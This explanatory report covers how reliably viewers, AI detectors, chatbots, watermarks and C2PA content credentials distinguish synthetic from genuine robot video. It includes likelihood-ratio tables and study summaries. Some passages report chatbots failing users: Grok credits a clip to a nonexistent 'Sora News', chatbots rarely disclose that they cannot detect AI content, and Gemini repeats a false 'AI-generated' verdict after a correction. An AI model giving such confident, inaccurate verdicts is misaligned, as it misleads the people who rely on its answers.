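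Greater overprecision went with more willingness to share clips that people judged to be filmed and less willingness to share clips they judged to be AI-generated. For robot footage, the first pattern is the troubling one, because a viewer who confidently accepts a synthetic clip is also likely to share it. The evidence is only correlational, though, and participants had to judge each clip's origin just before saying whether they would share it, which hardly anyone does while scrolling.

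Overprecise participants also leaned very slightly towards calling clips human-made. An increase of one standard deviation in overprecision moved the response criterion by 0.04, and the full model explained less than 2% of the differences between people.

Participants who were older, used generative AI more, or rated their own AI literacy higher tended to show more of all three forms of overconfidence. Older participants scored lower but did not rate themselves correspondingly lower. Heavy users and those who rated their AI literacy highly scored better, but their self-ratings were higher by an even wider margin. Republicans scored lower than Democrats but rated themselves similarly, and they showed more overestimation and overprecision.

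The literacy result partly reflects how literacy was measured. One of the three literacy questions asked people whether they agreed that they can tell if they are interacting with an AI or a "real human", which is close to asking how confident they are.

### How well the result holds elsewhere

The idea that people are bad at telling real footage from synthetic, and don't know it, comes in large part from a 2021 paper by Köbis, Doležalová and Soraperra subtitled "People cannot detect deepfakes but think they can". Newer studies have had more mixed results.

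Fatima, Wu and Uzun tested 490 people in the United States on AI-manipulated videos for a 2026 conference paper. According to OwnYourAI's *Beyond the Naked Eye*, a vendor's summary of the paper, accuracy was 66.3%, and 27.6% of participants were underconfident while 22.4% were overconfident. Confidence barely indicated whether participants had caught a manipulation, averaging 3.71 on a five-point scale when they did and 3.66 when they didn't.

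In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together*, Chen and Goh (2026) showed 195 people aged 21 to 40 four clips of public figures with sound, two genuine and two deepfaked. Participants judged 79% of the genuine clips and 72% of the deepfakes correctly, with nearly the same confidence in both (3.57 and 3.56 out of 5). The expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 0.24 on genuine clips and 0.32 on deepfakes.

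Those errors are less alarming than they look, because a short test produces large errors even for a perfectly calibrated viewer. Suppose a viewer is 75% sure of every verdict and is right 75% of the time. On two clips, this viewer can get only none, one or both right, so confidence and accuracy differ by at least 0.25, and by 0.28 on average. When Chen and Goh pooled all 390 judgements of each kind, the error was 0.13 on genuine clips and 0.14 on deepfakes. The sounder finding is that people misjudged deepfakes more often than genuine clips but were no less confident about them.

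The same paper lists an accuracy for each clue that participants relied on, such as 84% for a person's appearance in deepfakes, but these figures seem to show how often people used each clue, not how often it led them to the right answer. All eighteen match the share of clips on which participants ticked the clue (327 of 390 is 84%).

Polls mostly ask people to describe their confidence in words. Verasight's *Seven-in-ten Americans feel confident spotting AI-generated videos* reported a survey of 1,000 US adults from the same month as Xue and colleagues' experiment. Of those surveyed, 34% were fairly confident that they could recognise such videos and 11% were completely confident. It is hard to call these people wrong, because someone who is "fairly confident" might expect to get 60% right or 90%.

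The spring 2026 Yale Youth Poll added a test, though with still images. It surveyed 3,429 registered voters in March, 2,008 of them aged 18 to 34 (*What young voters think about Trump, ICE, Israel, and AI*, 2026). According to Dozier's *Gen Z’s Ability to Detect AI Is Far Lower Than You’d Expect* (2026), the test used two pairs of headshots, one from a stock-photo library and the other from Google's Nano Banana 2.0 image generator. Most respondents were highly confident, but 80% of the younger group "could identify AI images only 50 percent of the time".

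That sentence may mean that 80% scored exactly half, or that they scored half or less. Someone who guesses on each of four pictures will score half or less 69% of the time, so the second reading would fit a group with almost no skill. But four pictures are too few to show whether any one person's confidence was justified, and judging headshots is very different from judging video of a machine at work.

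### What feedback and warnings do

Telling people the right answer helps them somewhat. In *Fooling the Mind Twice* (Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026), 110 people judged 40 clips from each of two older deepfake collections, saw the answer after each judgment, and then judged the same clips again in a new order. Accuracy rose from 63.3% to 68.0% on one collection and from 59.5% to 68.2% on the other. Participants caught more fakes and wrongly rejected about as many genuine clips as before. Sensitivity (d′), calculated from their average rates, rose from 0.72 to 0.95 on the first collection and from 0.51 to 0.96 on the second.

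Because participants saw the same clips in both rounds, some of this gain must come from memory, and it is weak evidence of how they would do with new footage. Memory was also unreliable, since about a third of the second-round verdicts were wrong and participants changed roughly one in five of their correct first-round verdicts to incorrect ones.

At the end, participants rated their confidence at 78% for the first collection and 77% for the second, 12 and 13 points above their accuracy over both rounds. They gave these ratings after learning, clip by clip, how often they were wrong. Hashmi and colleagues asked about confidence only once per collection, so the experiment can't show whether the feedback had lowered it.

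Xue and colleagues cite earlier research on news judgements in which feedback on people's own performance made them less confident but no more accurate. That might still help people in the lowest quarter, but it would worsen the underconfidence of those in the highest.

Exposure to AI video has a similar effect. In *Seeing Is Not Believing*, Wolf, Samaradivakara and colleagues (2026) showed one group videos clearly disclosed as AI-generated and another group human-made videos, with 100 people in all. Both groups then watched only human-made videos. The group that had seen AI videos had more doubts about the later videos and less confidence in their own judgements.

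### How sure one look should make a viewer

A viewer's impression of a clip is a piece of evidence, and its strength is its likelihood ratio: how many times more probable the impression is if the clip is synthetic than if it is genuine. In the DF26 test by Shykula and colleagues, viewers called 52.6% of synthetic clips and 24.0% of genuine ones fake. This gives two ratios:

"Looks fake": 0.526 / 0.240 = 2.19

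"Looks genuine": 0.474 / 0.760 = 0.62

The viewer also needs the base rate, which is the share of such clips that are synthetic. If it is 10%, the odds that a clip is synthetic are 1 to 9, or 0.111, before the viewer judges it. An impression that the clip looks fake multiplies those odds by 2.19 to give 0.243, which is a probability of about 20% (0.243 / 1.243). An impression that it looks genuine multiplies the original odds by 0.62, which lowers the probability to about 6%.

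| Share of clips that are synthetic | Chance that this one is, if it looks fake | Chance that this one is, if it looks genuine |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4% | 1% |
| 10% | 20% | 6% |
| 30% | 48% | 21% |
| 50% | 69% | 38% |
| 80% | 90% | 71% |

In the 10% row, a clip that looks fake is still probably genuine, and in the 80% row, a clip that looks genuine is probably synthetic. For a viewer who is average at spotting fakes, a clip's appearance should decide the verdict only when the base rate of synthetic clips is between 31% and 62%. Below that range the viewer should judge every clip genuine, and above it every clip synthetic, and let appearance affect only how sure to be.

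The 50% row fits experiments in which half the clips are synthetic. It implies that an average viewer should be 69% sure after judging a clip fake and 62% sure after judging one genuine. Xue and colleagues' participants were 64% sure on average. Participants may expect an even mix in an experiment. Nobody told the DF26 viewers the proportion, yet the number of clips they called real clustered around 15 in 30, the true number. People who expect the same mix in a feed where one clip in ten is synthetic will be much too sure when they judge a clip fake.

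The ratios are averages over several generators. For image-to-video clips from LTX 2.3, the first ratio is 0.252 / 0.240, or 1.05, so a judgment of "looks fake" would raise a 10% chance that a clip is synthetic only to 10.4%. For Grok Imagine clips, the ratio is 3.19 and the chance would rise to 26%. Someone watching a clip in a feed doesn't know which generator's ratio to use.

An impossible event in a clip is much stronger evidence that it is synthetic than an impression is. Suppose that a plate vanishes from the rack a robot is loading, and that errors this plain occur in 20% of synthetic clips and 0.5% of genuine ones, where a hidden cut might cause them. The likelihood ratio is then 0.20 / 0.005, or 40, which raises a 10% chance that the clip is synthetic to 82%. Finding no such error gives a ratio of 0.80 / 0.995, which lowers the chance only to about 8%. These rates are invented, but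 for any flaw that most synthetic clips lack, finding it is stronger evidence than not finding it. A viewer can therefore be justifiably sure after one look that a clip is synthetic, but when the base rate of synthetic clips is high, can hardly ever be as sure from looking alone that a clip is genuine.

In Xue and colleagues' data, how certain people felt was almost unrelated to whether they were correct. A viewer who feels 95% sure that a clip is fake, but cannot point to anything in it that suggests this, should therefore treat the feeling as weak evidence, no stronger than anyone else's.

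### Why nobody knows the base rate for robot clips

The calculation requires the share of robot clips that are synthetic, which nobody has measured. That share depends first on which clips are counted. It is presumably close to zero on the official channel of a company that sells the robot, and may be high on an anonymous account that posts a new amazing feat every day. For a particular viewer, the relevant clips are those that reach their feed, and platforms choose those to hold attention. Generated footage can show a robot doing something more striking than any real robot can, so a feed could easily contain a larger share of synthetic clips than the platform as a whole.

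Counting by eye doesn't solve the problem either. If 10% of clips were synthetic, a panel that judged as the DF26 viewers did would call about 27% fake. A researcher could correct for this by rearranging the sum:

true share = (share called fake − false-alarm rate) / (hit rate − false-alarm rate)

The estimated share of synthetic clips is very sensitive to the false-alarm rate, which nobody has measured for robot footage. If the panel called 27% of clips fake, a false-alarm rate of 20% would imply that 21% were synthetic, a rate of 24% would imply about 10%, and a rate of 27% would imply none.

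OwnYourAI reports that 63.7% of Fatima and colleagues' participants thought AI-manipulated media made up between 6% and 30% of social media content. This is a belief about all subjects and all kinds of manipulation, so it doesn't measure how many robot clips are synthetic. Even if it were right, a clip that looks fake could have anywhere from a 12% to a 48% chance of being synthetic, depending on the true share within that range. A careful viewer can do this calculation at both ends of a plausible range. If the conclusion changes, the clip's appearance isn't enough to tell whether it is synthetic.

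New generators also move the number. Any estimate made before a popular release may be out of date within weeks.

### Many commenters, one impression

Clips of robots often draw dozens of comments reading "AI" or "fake". If ten commenters were independent witnesses, each with a likelihood ratio of 2.19, their joint ratio would be 2.19^10, or about 2,500. That would raise a 10% chance that the clip was synthetic to 99.6%.

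Commenters' judgments are correlated because they are all looking at the same footage. Suppose that half of synthetic clips and a fifth of genuine ones have a look that makes everyone say "fake", and that nobody says it about the rest. The first "fake" comment is then 2.5 times as likely on a synthetic clip as on a genuine one (0.5 / 0.2), which raises a 10% chance that the clip is synthetic to 22%. The next thousand comments add no evidence, because they are predictable from the first. Real viewers disagree more than this, so the true probability lies somewhere between this result and the one that treats comments as independent.

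Clips vary widely in how accurately people judge them. In Xue and colleagues' pilot test, the share of viewers who judged a clip correctly ranged from 25% to 88% among the clips that the researchers later used. When three in four people misjudge a clip, asking more people only makes a wrong majority more likely. *Beyond Seeing Is Believing*, a crowdsourcing study of deepfakes with sound, collected ten judgements on each of 96 videos. Pooling the judgements made the verdicts more stable but could not catch the manipulations that most workers missed.

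Comments are also a biased sample of viewers' impressions. Viewers who notice nothing odd rarely post to say so, and those who do post have often read the comments above theirs. If 5% of a million viewers mistake a genuine clip for a fake and 1% of those viewers say so, the clip gets 500 comments calling it fake.

A comment is more useful when it includes evidence that others can check, rather than only an impression. Examples are a link to the original upload or the timestamp where a cup passes through the robot's fingers. Replies that agree add very little unless their writers checked the evidence themselves.

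## What detection software and chatbots add

Commenters who call a clip fake sometimes post an AI detector's score as proof. The score is the same sort of evidence as a viewer's impression, though it looks more objective because it is a number from a program.

Developers build a detector by training a model on clips known to be genuine or fake. The model learns statistical differences between the two, including some that people cannot see. The detector gives each new clip a score, often as a percentage. Someone must choose the threshold above which a score counts as "AI", and that threshold works like a viewer's cut-off.

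Researchers often compare detectors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which doesn't depend on the threshold. AUROC is the percentage chance that a randomly chosen synthetic clip scores higher than a randomly chosen genuine one. A perfect detector gets 100 and random guessing gets 50. A detector below 50 tends to score genuine clips higher than synthetic ones. A viewer's sensitivity converts to the same scale, because the side-by-side test in signal detection theory measures the same probability. On the usual bell-curve assumptions, the DF26 viewers' d′ of 0.77 corresponds to an AUROC of about 71.

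### New generators, old training data

Shykula and colleagues tested nine published detectors on the DF26 clips. All nine were trained on FaceForensics++, a 2019 collection of manipulated faces. Two of them, which analyse changes from frame to frame, had AUROCs of 94.3 and 92.3 on CelebDF++, a collection of face swaps and animated faces, but 49.8 and 63.1 on DF26. The best of the nine on DF26, GenD-PE, reached 69.7, about level with the student volunteers.

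Scores for individual generators varied much more. One detector scored 92.9 on text-to-video clips from Wan 2.2 but 26.7 on clips from Veo 3.1, so it usually rated genuine footage as more suspicious than Veo's clips. Software and people seem to rely on different traces. Eight of the nine detectors scored below 50 on Grok Imagine, whose clips viewers caught most often, while three scored between 79 and 84 on LTX 2.3's image-to-video clips, which viewers could not tell from real footage.

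Shykula and colleagues then retrained GenD-PE on clips of official statements from one newer generator, HunyuanVideo 1.5, and tested it on other kinds of scene. Its AUROC rose from 66.5 to 96.8 on Grok Imagine and from 76.6 to 95.6 on Veo 3.1. On Kling 3.0 it stayed at about 70, and on LTX image-to-video clips it fell from 86.5 to 67.0. Training on LTX clips instead lowered the average AUROC across all generators. Outdated training data therefore explains much of the failure, but newer data helps with only some generators, in no obvious pattern.

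Liang and colleagues found a similar sharp drop in performance when they tested seven other detectors on their crisis clips. The detectors' published AUROCs ranged from 67.6 to 98.6, but their average on the new clips was between 43.9 and 57.3, depending on the generator. When set to flag 5% of genuine clips as synthetic, the detectors caught on average between 2.8% and 7.5% of each generator's clips, compared with 5% for random flagging.

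A detector can also learn to judge clips by something irrelevant, such as their length. Skyra, a language model trained to spot generated video, receives a clip's frames with timestamps. When Liang and colleagues set the length of one generator's clips to about five seconds, one version of Skyra caught 96.4% of them, up from 33.8%. When they then replaced the timestamps with frame numbers and left the pictures unchanged, its average accuracy across generators fell from 68.5% to 54.4%. In Skyra's training data, ending at exactly five seconds correlated with one of the two labels, so the model had probably learned to judge clips partly by their length.

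Reposting makes detection even harder. Liang and colleagues simulated reposting by re-encoding clips, halving their resolution, cutting the frame rate to eight frames a second and adding a news badge. Across five set-ups of specially trained language models, the share of synthetic clips caught fell from 46.0% to 1.4%. Adding only the badge to re-encoded clips cut the share from 29.9% to 14.0%, although the badge changed nothing in the scene.

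### Software against people

*Human–AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos* (Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian, 2026) compared 200 people with 95 detectors on two sets of 1,000 videos, half of them fake. DF40 comes from YouTube footage, and CharadesDF shows people doing everyday things at home, filmed on their own devices. People were right 74.3% of the time on DF40 and 78.4% on CharadesDF, compared with 61.0% and 53.7% for the average detector. The CharadesDF fakes were face swaps, so these figures may not apply to fully generated video.

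Pooling the ratings of about six people per video raised accuracy to 89.0% on DF40 and 92.8% on CharadesDF. Adding the pooled detectors raised accuracy on DF40 to 94.1% but lowered it slightly on CharadesDF, to 92.4%. The detectors helped only on DF40, where they worked reasonably well on their own.

Combining panels of people with detectors did eliminate confident errors on DF40. Postiglione and colleagues defined these as probability estimates that were off by more than 0.7, such as giving a genuine video an 80% chance of being fake. Single viewers made such errors on 19.0% of judgements, single detectors on 27.9%, and panels of people without detectors on 1.9%.

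People and detectors also tended to err in opposite directions. The human panels were confidently wrong in 27 cases, and in 22 of them they had accepted a deepfake as genuine. The pooled detectors made only eight confident errors, all on genuine videos that they flagged as fake. No video fooled both groups, but chance alone would rarely have produced an overlap, since there were only 19 human failures and one detector failure among the 1,000 DF40 videos.

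Liang and colleagues' results suggest that chatbots and people miss some of the same generated clips. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro caught about 50% of generated clips from a mix of generators, but only 34% of the 633 clips from the same mix that had fooled all five human reviewers.

*Is this real?* (Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), the University of Florida research that linked detection to analytical thinking, found that detection software did better than people on still faces but worse on video. On still images, a detector was right 97% of the time, compared with 49% for 2,203 students. On 70 ten-second videos, 1,901 other students were right 63% of the time, compared with 49% for the better of two detectors. That detector flagged 83% of the fakes and 86% of the genuine videos, so it labelled most videos fake, whether or not they were.

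Something other than movement may explain the reversal. The image detector was already known to catch fakes from the family of generators that made the test faces, while the video detectors were tested on a collection they had not been trained on. Both the fakes and the detectors were also several years old.

### Asking a chatbot

Users of X often ask its chatbot, Grok, whether a video is real. Chomnalez and Marchl (2026), in *AI Fools Itself*, tested how well three chatbots answer that question for NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online. They made 20 videos of false news stories with OpenAI's Sora generator, removed the moving Sora logo with a free tool, and asked each chatbot "is this real" and "is this AI-generated" about each video. Grok failed on 95% of the 40 prompts, ChatGPT on 92.5% and Gemini on 78%, with refusals counted as failures. The Decoder presumed the versions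 were Grok 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash.

With the logo left in place, the failure rates dropped to 30%, 7.5% and zero, though Grok attributed one of these videos to "Sora News", a nonexistent organisation. The chatbots seem to have relied heavily on the logo. Wang and colleagues saw the same pattern with ASMR clips. GPT-5 was 95% accurate on clips from Sora 2 and 55% on clips from Veo 3.1 Fast, and models' scores fell once the researchers removed the Sora logo.

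An OpenAI spokesperson acknowledged to NewsGuard that ChatGPT cannot determine whether content is AI-generated. The chatbots NewsGuard tested warned users of this limitation in only 2.5% to 13% of tests. The test included no genuine clips, so it measured how often the chatbots recognized synthetic footage but not how often they mistook genuine footage for synthetic.

Liang and colleagues tested newer models on genuine and generated clips. GPT-5.5 identified between 2.9% and 4.4% of the generated clips, depending on the prompt, and accepted more than 99.2% of the genuine ones. When asked for a numerical rating, it had an AUROC of 62.1, so it could distinguish the clips somewhat better than chance but was extremely biased towards answering "real". If a clip had a 10% chance of being synthetic, a "real" verdict from GPT-5.5 would lower that chance only to about 9.7%.

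Gemini 3.1 Pro was right on 63.4% of clips when genuine and synthetic clips counted equally. Its accuracy varied by video generator, from 54.3% for Seedance 2.0 to 74.5% for LTX. The human reviewers scored about 66%. These results date from August 2026, and later models may do better.

Chatbots have improved faster on still images than on video. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) compared 19 models with 1,667 people and found that the best models now beat young adults, but that their confidence is a poor guide to whether they are right. The visual clues the models cited also matched their verdicts rather than whether the portrait was real. If a chatbot points to odd lighting or a strange hand, that is useful only if the viewer can find the flaw in the clip.

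Chatbots also mistake genuine footage for synthetic. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, found that Gemini 3.1 Pro described genuine but falsely captioned footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates as AI-generated, and that it repeated the error after Full Fact had published a correction.

### What "98% AI" means

A reading of "98% AI" means that the clip closely resembles the fakes in the tool's training data, not that it has a 98% chance of being synthetic. Converting the reading into a probability takes the same calculation as for a viewer's impression, but with the tool's error rates on similar footage. The table uses error rates from the tests above to show how much an "AI" verdict would raise an initial 10% chance that a clip is synthetic.

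| Source of the "AI" verdict | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the clip is synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imaginary tool, right on 98% of both kinds | 98% | 2% | 49 | 84% |
| Average DF26 viewer | 52.6% | 24.0% | 2.2 | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, crisis clips | about 53% | about 26% | 2.0 | 18% |
| GenD-PE, DF26 clips | 64.1% | 35.9% | 1.8 | 17% |
| Seven detectors, open-source generators | 6.7% | 5% | 1.3 | 13% |
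| Seven detectors, commercial generators | 4.4% | 5% | 0.9 | 9% |

The GenD-PE row uses the threshold at which its two error rates are equal. In the last row, the verdict is slightly more common for genuine clips than for synthetic ones, so it should make a viewer a little less suspicious.

A detector's confidence score is a poor guide to whether its verdict is right, though a very high score might be stronger evidence than a bare "AI" verdict. In Postiglione and colleagues' DF40 test, detectors' confidence averaged 84.5% when they were right and 80.6% when they were wrong, whereas people's averaged 87.4% and 73.8%. Pehlivanoglu and colleagues' better video detector gave about 63% of videos a score above 0.9, although only half were fake, so it must have rated at least a quarter of the genuine videos as more than 90% likely to be fake.

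A detector's advertised accuracy can't replace error rates measured on the relevant generator and kind of footage. *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users* (Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez, 2026) quotes a claim of 98.9% from the company AI or Not, which measured it on a public academic data set. The DF26 detectors also scored high on academic data. When those error rates are unknown, it is safest to give a tool's result the same weight as one more viewer's impression, a likelihood ratio of about 2. No published test covers robot footage, and detectors trained on faces may work poorly on it.

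In *These tools say they can spot AI fakes. Do they really work?* (2026), New York Times reporters ran more than 1,000 scans on over a dozen detectors and chatbots. Few of the tools could handle video, but those that could did well on genuine recordings such as iPhone footage and news clips.

Detectors may be less accurate on footage that has been filtered or edited. Blachez and colleagues describe a genuine video of Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, in a café, which he posted to refute rumours of his death. The detector Hive rated it 96.9% likely to be AI-generated, apparently because a filter or light edit had blurred the background, and X users cited the rating as proof that he was dead. Hive had correctly identified all 15 genuine photographs in NewsGuard's test.

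NewsGuard also asked AI tools to improve the lighting and blur the background of those photographs. The five detectors flagged between 27% and 93% of the edited versions. A robotics company might make the same edits to footage of a real demonstration, and a rival or sceptic could then post a detector's result as evidence of fraud.

Someone who wants to discredit a genuine picture can do so more easily by trying several tools and showing only a result that flags it. The five tools wrongly flagged 40%, 20%, 6.7%, 0% and 0% of the unedited photographs. If their errors were independent, at least one would flag about 55% of genuine pictures. A "real" result is no safer, since detectors also missed a disputed clip of the Humanoid Robot Games, a sports competition for robots.

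### How a watermark match differs

Gemini did badly on Sora videos without the logo, but it recognised all five images that Chomnalez and Marchl had made with Google's image generator and stripped of visible marks. Google embeds an invisible watermark called SynthID in its output, and Gemini can check for it. According to the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), anyone can upload an image or video to Gemini for this check. OpenAI has also adopted SynthID, but its checking tool covers only still images and audio.

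A detector estimates whether a clip resembles known fakes, while a watermark check looks for a specific signal that a generator put there. The watermark check should therefore rarely flag genuine camera footage, but it misses every synthetic clip that never had the mark or has lost it. Suppose, for illustration, that 30% of synthetic robot clips carry a readable mark and that the check wrongly reports a mark in 1 of every 10,000 genuine clips. A match then has a likelihood ratio of 3,000 and raises a 10% chance that the clip is synthetic to 99.7%. Finding no mark lowers the 10% chance only to about 7%. A match can therefore settle whether a generator was involved, but a missing mark is very weak evidence that a clip is genuine.

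This applies only to hidden marks that are hard to forge. Anyone can paste a visible logo onto genuine footage, and some detectors treat it as a sign of AI. In *RobustSora* (2025), adding Sora's logo pattern to real videos cut specialised detectors' accuracy on them by about six or seven percentage points.

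## Checking a file's origin with content credentials and watermarks

Viewers and detection software both rely on flaws in the picture, so both have a harder time as generators improve. Content credentials avoid this problem because they don't depend on how realistic the footage looks. They are signed records, attached to a media file, of what made the file and how people later edited it. Checking them is reliable only if the record reaches the viewer intact and the signer was honest.

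The standard for content credentials comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body that Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and Truepic founded in 2021. The current version, 2.4, dates from April 2026.

### How a camera signs a clip

Suppose a robotics company films its robot loading a dishwasher with a camera that follows the standard. Under C2PA's specification, the camera's software builds the record in five steps:

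1. It writes statements about the file, called assertions. These can include the action that brought the file into existence ("created"), the time, the camera model and the type of source, such as a camera or a generative model.
2. It computes a hash of the video, which is a short code derived from the data. The same data always give the same hash, but changing one pixel gives a completely different one. C2PA calls this hash the hard binding, because it ties the record to one particular file.
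3. It lists the assertions, including the hash, in a document called the claim.
4. It signs the claim with a private key, a secret number that the signer controls. Anyone can check the signature with a matching public key, but only the holder of the private key can produce it.
5. It packs the assertions, the claim and the signature into a manifest and embeds this in the video file. "Content credential" is the everyday name for a manifest.

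A signature shows only that somebody with a key signed the claim. Certificate authorities issue certificates that connect keys to names, and C2PA keeps a trust list of the authorities it accepts. The name is usually that of the company that made the camera or the software, so a record from a Sony camera can show that a Sony key signed the clip, but not that a robotics company filmed it.

Editing changes the data, so the camera's hash no longer matches. An editing program that supports the standard writes a second manifest, which starts with an "opened" action pointing to the camera's manifest and then lists the edits. The program also hashes the first manifest before signing the second. Katz (2026) writes in *AI Content Must Now Carry a Label. Cameras Are Next* that a quick check will then reveal any later tampering with the first manifest. Katz heads policy at Encypher, which builds provenance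 tools, and so has an interest in the standard's success.

Generators fill in the same fields. C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to Identify Synthetic and Non Synthetic Content* (2026), a guide for developers, gives separate source type values for content a model made entirely, content a model altered, and composites with at least one generated element. The record can also mark which part of the frame a model changed. If the robotics company uses AI to blur the kitchen behind its robot, the record can show that AI changed the background but not the arm, which a detector that reports a single score for the clip can't show.

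A generator can also list the prompt and any reference images in a file's content credentials. This information is missing from the dispute over whether Seedance made Ruairí Robinson's fight scene from a two-line prompt or from footage of stuntmen. But a user who wanted to hide the reference footage could delete the credentials.

### What a check proves

Anyone can upload a file to a free checking site. C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) lists three results, and a record can also be invalid.

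| Result | Meaning | What it adds for a robot clip |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted | The record is intact and the signer is on the trust list | A known company's key signed these statements about this file |
| Valid | The record is intact, but the signer may not be on the list | Somebody signed the file, possibly a forger with a home-made certificate |
| Invalid | The record or the file does not match what the signer signed | Something changed, perhaps innocently |
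| None found | The file has no record | Very little |

"Valid" sounds more reassuring than it should, since it describes the record's condition and not the signer's reputation.

Even a trusted result doesn't prove that the signed statements are true. A signature certifies that nobody has changed the record since signing (*Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, 2026), but legitimate signers can sign misleading statements. In Microsoft's report *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) add that how much people should trust the content depends on how much they trust the signer.

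If a camera that signs its files filmed a robot folding a towel under a hidden operator's control, the clip would get a trusted record with the correct device and time. The record would not include who controlled the robot, because it describes only the file.

A forger can also use a camera that signs its files to film a screen playing a synthetic clip. As Katz notes, the camera will then correctly sign that it captured the image. Sony addresses this by storing depth information with the picture, which shows whether the lens faced a real scene or a flat screen.

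C2PA advises people to treat content without a credential cautiously. Katz, writing about courts, argues that a missing record proves little by itself, because many cameras don't create one and platforms routinely remove them. Invented but plausible rates support Katz. Suppose 2% of genuine robot clips and 1 in 10,000 synthetic clips reach viewers with a trusted camera record. If a clip has a 10% chance of being synthetic, finding a record lowers that chance to about 0.06%, while finding none raises it only to 10.2%.

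The strength of a trusted record as evidence depends almost entirely on how rarely forgers get one. If 1 synthetic clip in 100 had a false camera record, finding a record would lower the chance that a clip is synthetic only from 10% to about 5%.

### How a watermark can recover a lost record

Unlike a file's record, which is easy to separate from its pictures, a watermark is part of the pictures. An encoder changes the pixels in a pattern too faint to see, and a decoder later looks for that pattern. According to Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*, SynthID usually survives rescaling, recolouring and compression, but may become undetectable after many alterations.

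A watermark holds much less information than a signed record, so C2PA's solution is to store a full copy of the record in an online repository and put a reference to it in the watermark. If a platform deletes the embedded record, a checker can read the reference from the pixels and retrieve the stored copy. C2PA calls this a durable content credential.

Fingerprinting is another way to trace a video's origin. Software computes a code from the frames, stores it with the record, and later searches for the closest match, much as a music app identifies a song. Fingerprinting adds nothing to the video, so it works on footage without a watermark, but a match is only probable. Young and colleagues favour combining the signed record with a watermark for results shown to the public, and would keep fingerprints for manual investigation of important cases.

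A file's content credential and its watermark can also contradict each other. If someone removes the credential from a synthetic robot clip and then trims the clip in an editor that signs its output, the editor creates a new credential that lists a human edit and no AI. The new credential is intact and its signer is trusted, but the generator's watermark is still in the pixels, so a viewer who checks only the credential would miss the AI origin.

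OpenAI uses both SynthID watermarks and C2PA records on its images, and its public checking page, OpenAI Verify, looks for either a watermark or a trusted C2PA record linked to the company. The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google's SynthID* reported at the preview in May 2026 that these measures covered only OpenAI's own products. OpenAI's help page lists images, audio files and PDFs as supported, but not video.

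Verify therefore can't check a robot clip, but it can check a still photograph of a robot that someone may have used as the clip's first frame. A negative result wouldn't rule out another company's generator. The credential and watermark checks can also give different results for the same file. A sample result on OpenAI's developer page *Content provenance* shows a trusted credential but no SynthID watermark.

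Public checking tools can also help forgers. A forger can alter a clip slightly, run it through the tool, and repeat until the tool no longer detects the watermark. Young and colleagues call this an oracle attack and recommend extra safeguards, such as several watermarks in each file, before a company makes its watermark decoder public.

### One clip from the camera to a repost

The dishwasher clip passes through several hands before most people see it, and its record can disappear at each stage.

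**Filming.** The record exists only if the company used a device that signs video and left signing switched on. A device that signs photographs may not sign video.

A company might edit signed footage of an AI demonstration by cutting the failed attempts, speeding up the rest and adding music. Editing software that supports content credentials adds to the file's record, but it may log the changes only as "edited", which can mean either a colour correction or an eightfold increase in speed. Other software drops the record on export. If the company also publishes the signed original, viewers can compare the two.

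A platform usually compresses an uploaded video, which changes its data, so the hash in the editor's manifest no longer matches. The platform therefore has to add its own manifest, which covers the compressed copy and points to the editor's manifest. If it discards the editor's manifest instead, viewers get a file with no record of its origin.

When a viewer records the clip from a phone screen and reposts it elsewhere with a new caption, the recording is a new file with no link to the original. A watermark might survive, but camera footage doesn't have one unless the company added it. Without a watermark, a fingerprint search is the only automatic way to find the original record.

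Someone who sees the repost can still look for the company's own upload and check that. This takes more effort than clicking a badge, but it works even when every automatic link to the original has failed.

### What platforms keep and show

*We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (The Washington Post, October 2025) tested whether platforms keep a video's content credential after upload. Reporters generated a video with OpenAI's Sora, confirmed that its credential listed OpenAI and generative AI, and posted it to eight platforms with the default settings. All eight removed the credential. Only YouTube labelled the video, with the words "Altered or synthetic content" in a description that viewers had to click to see.

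A missing credential on a clip from one of those platforms would not have been evidence either way, because genuine and synthetic clips both lost their records. However, the test used a single clip, and platforms have changed since.

Indicator, a publication about digital deception, ran larger audits of the labels that platforms display. In the first, from October 2025, it posted 516 AI-generated images and videos on five platforms. The platforms correctly labelled 169 (33%). TikTok labelled only the content made with its own tool.

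Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* reported a second audit in March 2026, which used more than 200 images and videos made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Every platform except Instagram had improved. The table uses the audit's results to calculate how much a missing label should reassure a viewer who initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a clip is synthetic.

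| Platform | Synthetic posts labelled | Chance that an unlabelled clip is synthetic, if all synthetic clips come from such tools | The same, if only half do |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn, Pinterest | 67% | 3.5% | 6.9% |
| YouTube | about 50% | 5.3% | 7.7% |
| TikTok | about a third | 6.9% | 8.5% |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105) | 8.7% | 9.4% |

These figures assume that platforms never label genuine clips by mistake and that they label synthetic video as reliably as the audit's mix of images and video. The last column is closer to real life, because people who want to deceive can choose a generator that leaves no mark. On Instagram, a missing label is almost no evidence that a clip is genuine.

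Some gaps came from companies using different marks or failing to read each other's. The IPTC, the press industry's technical standards body, reports in *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* that Instagram recognised some of Meta AI's images, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not, because Meta used an unsigned metadata field. Pinterest read OpenAI's credentials but not Google's.

Where automatic marks fail, platforms rely on creators to disclose AI use. The Star's *AI videos have flooded social media. No one was ready* (2025) cites a fake TikTok video of the White House, with a voice-over imitating Donald Trump, that drew more than 3 million views in a few days without an AI label.

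### When the signing itself fails

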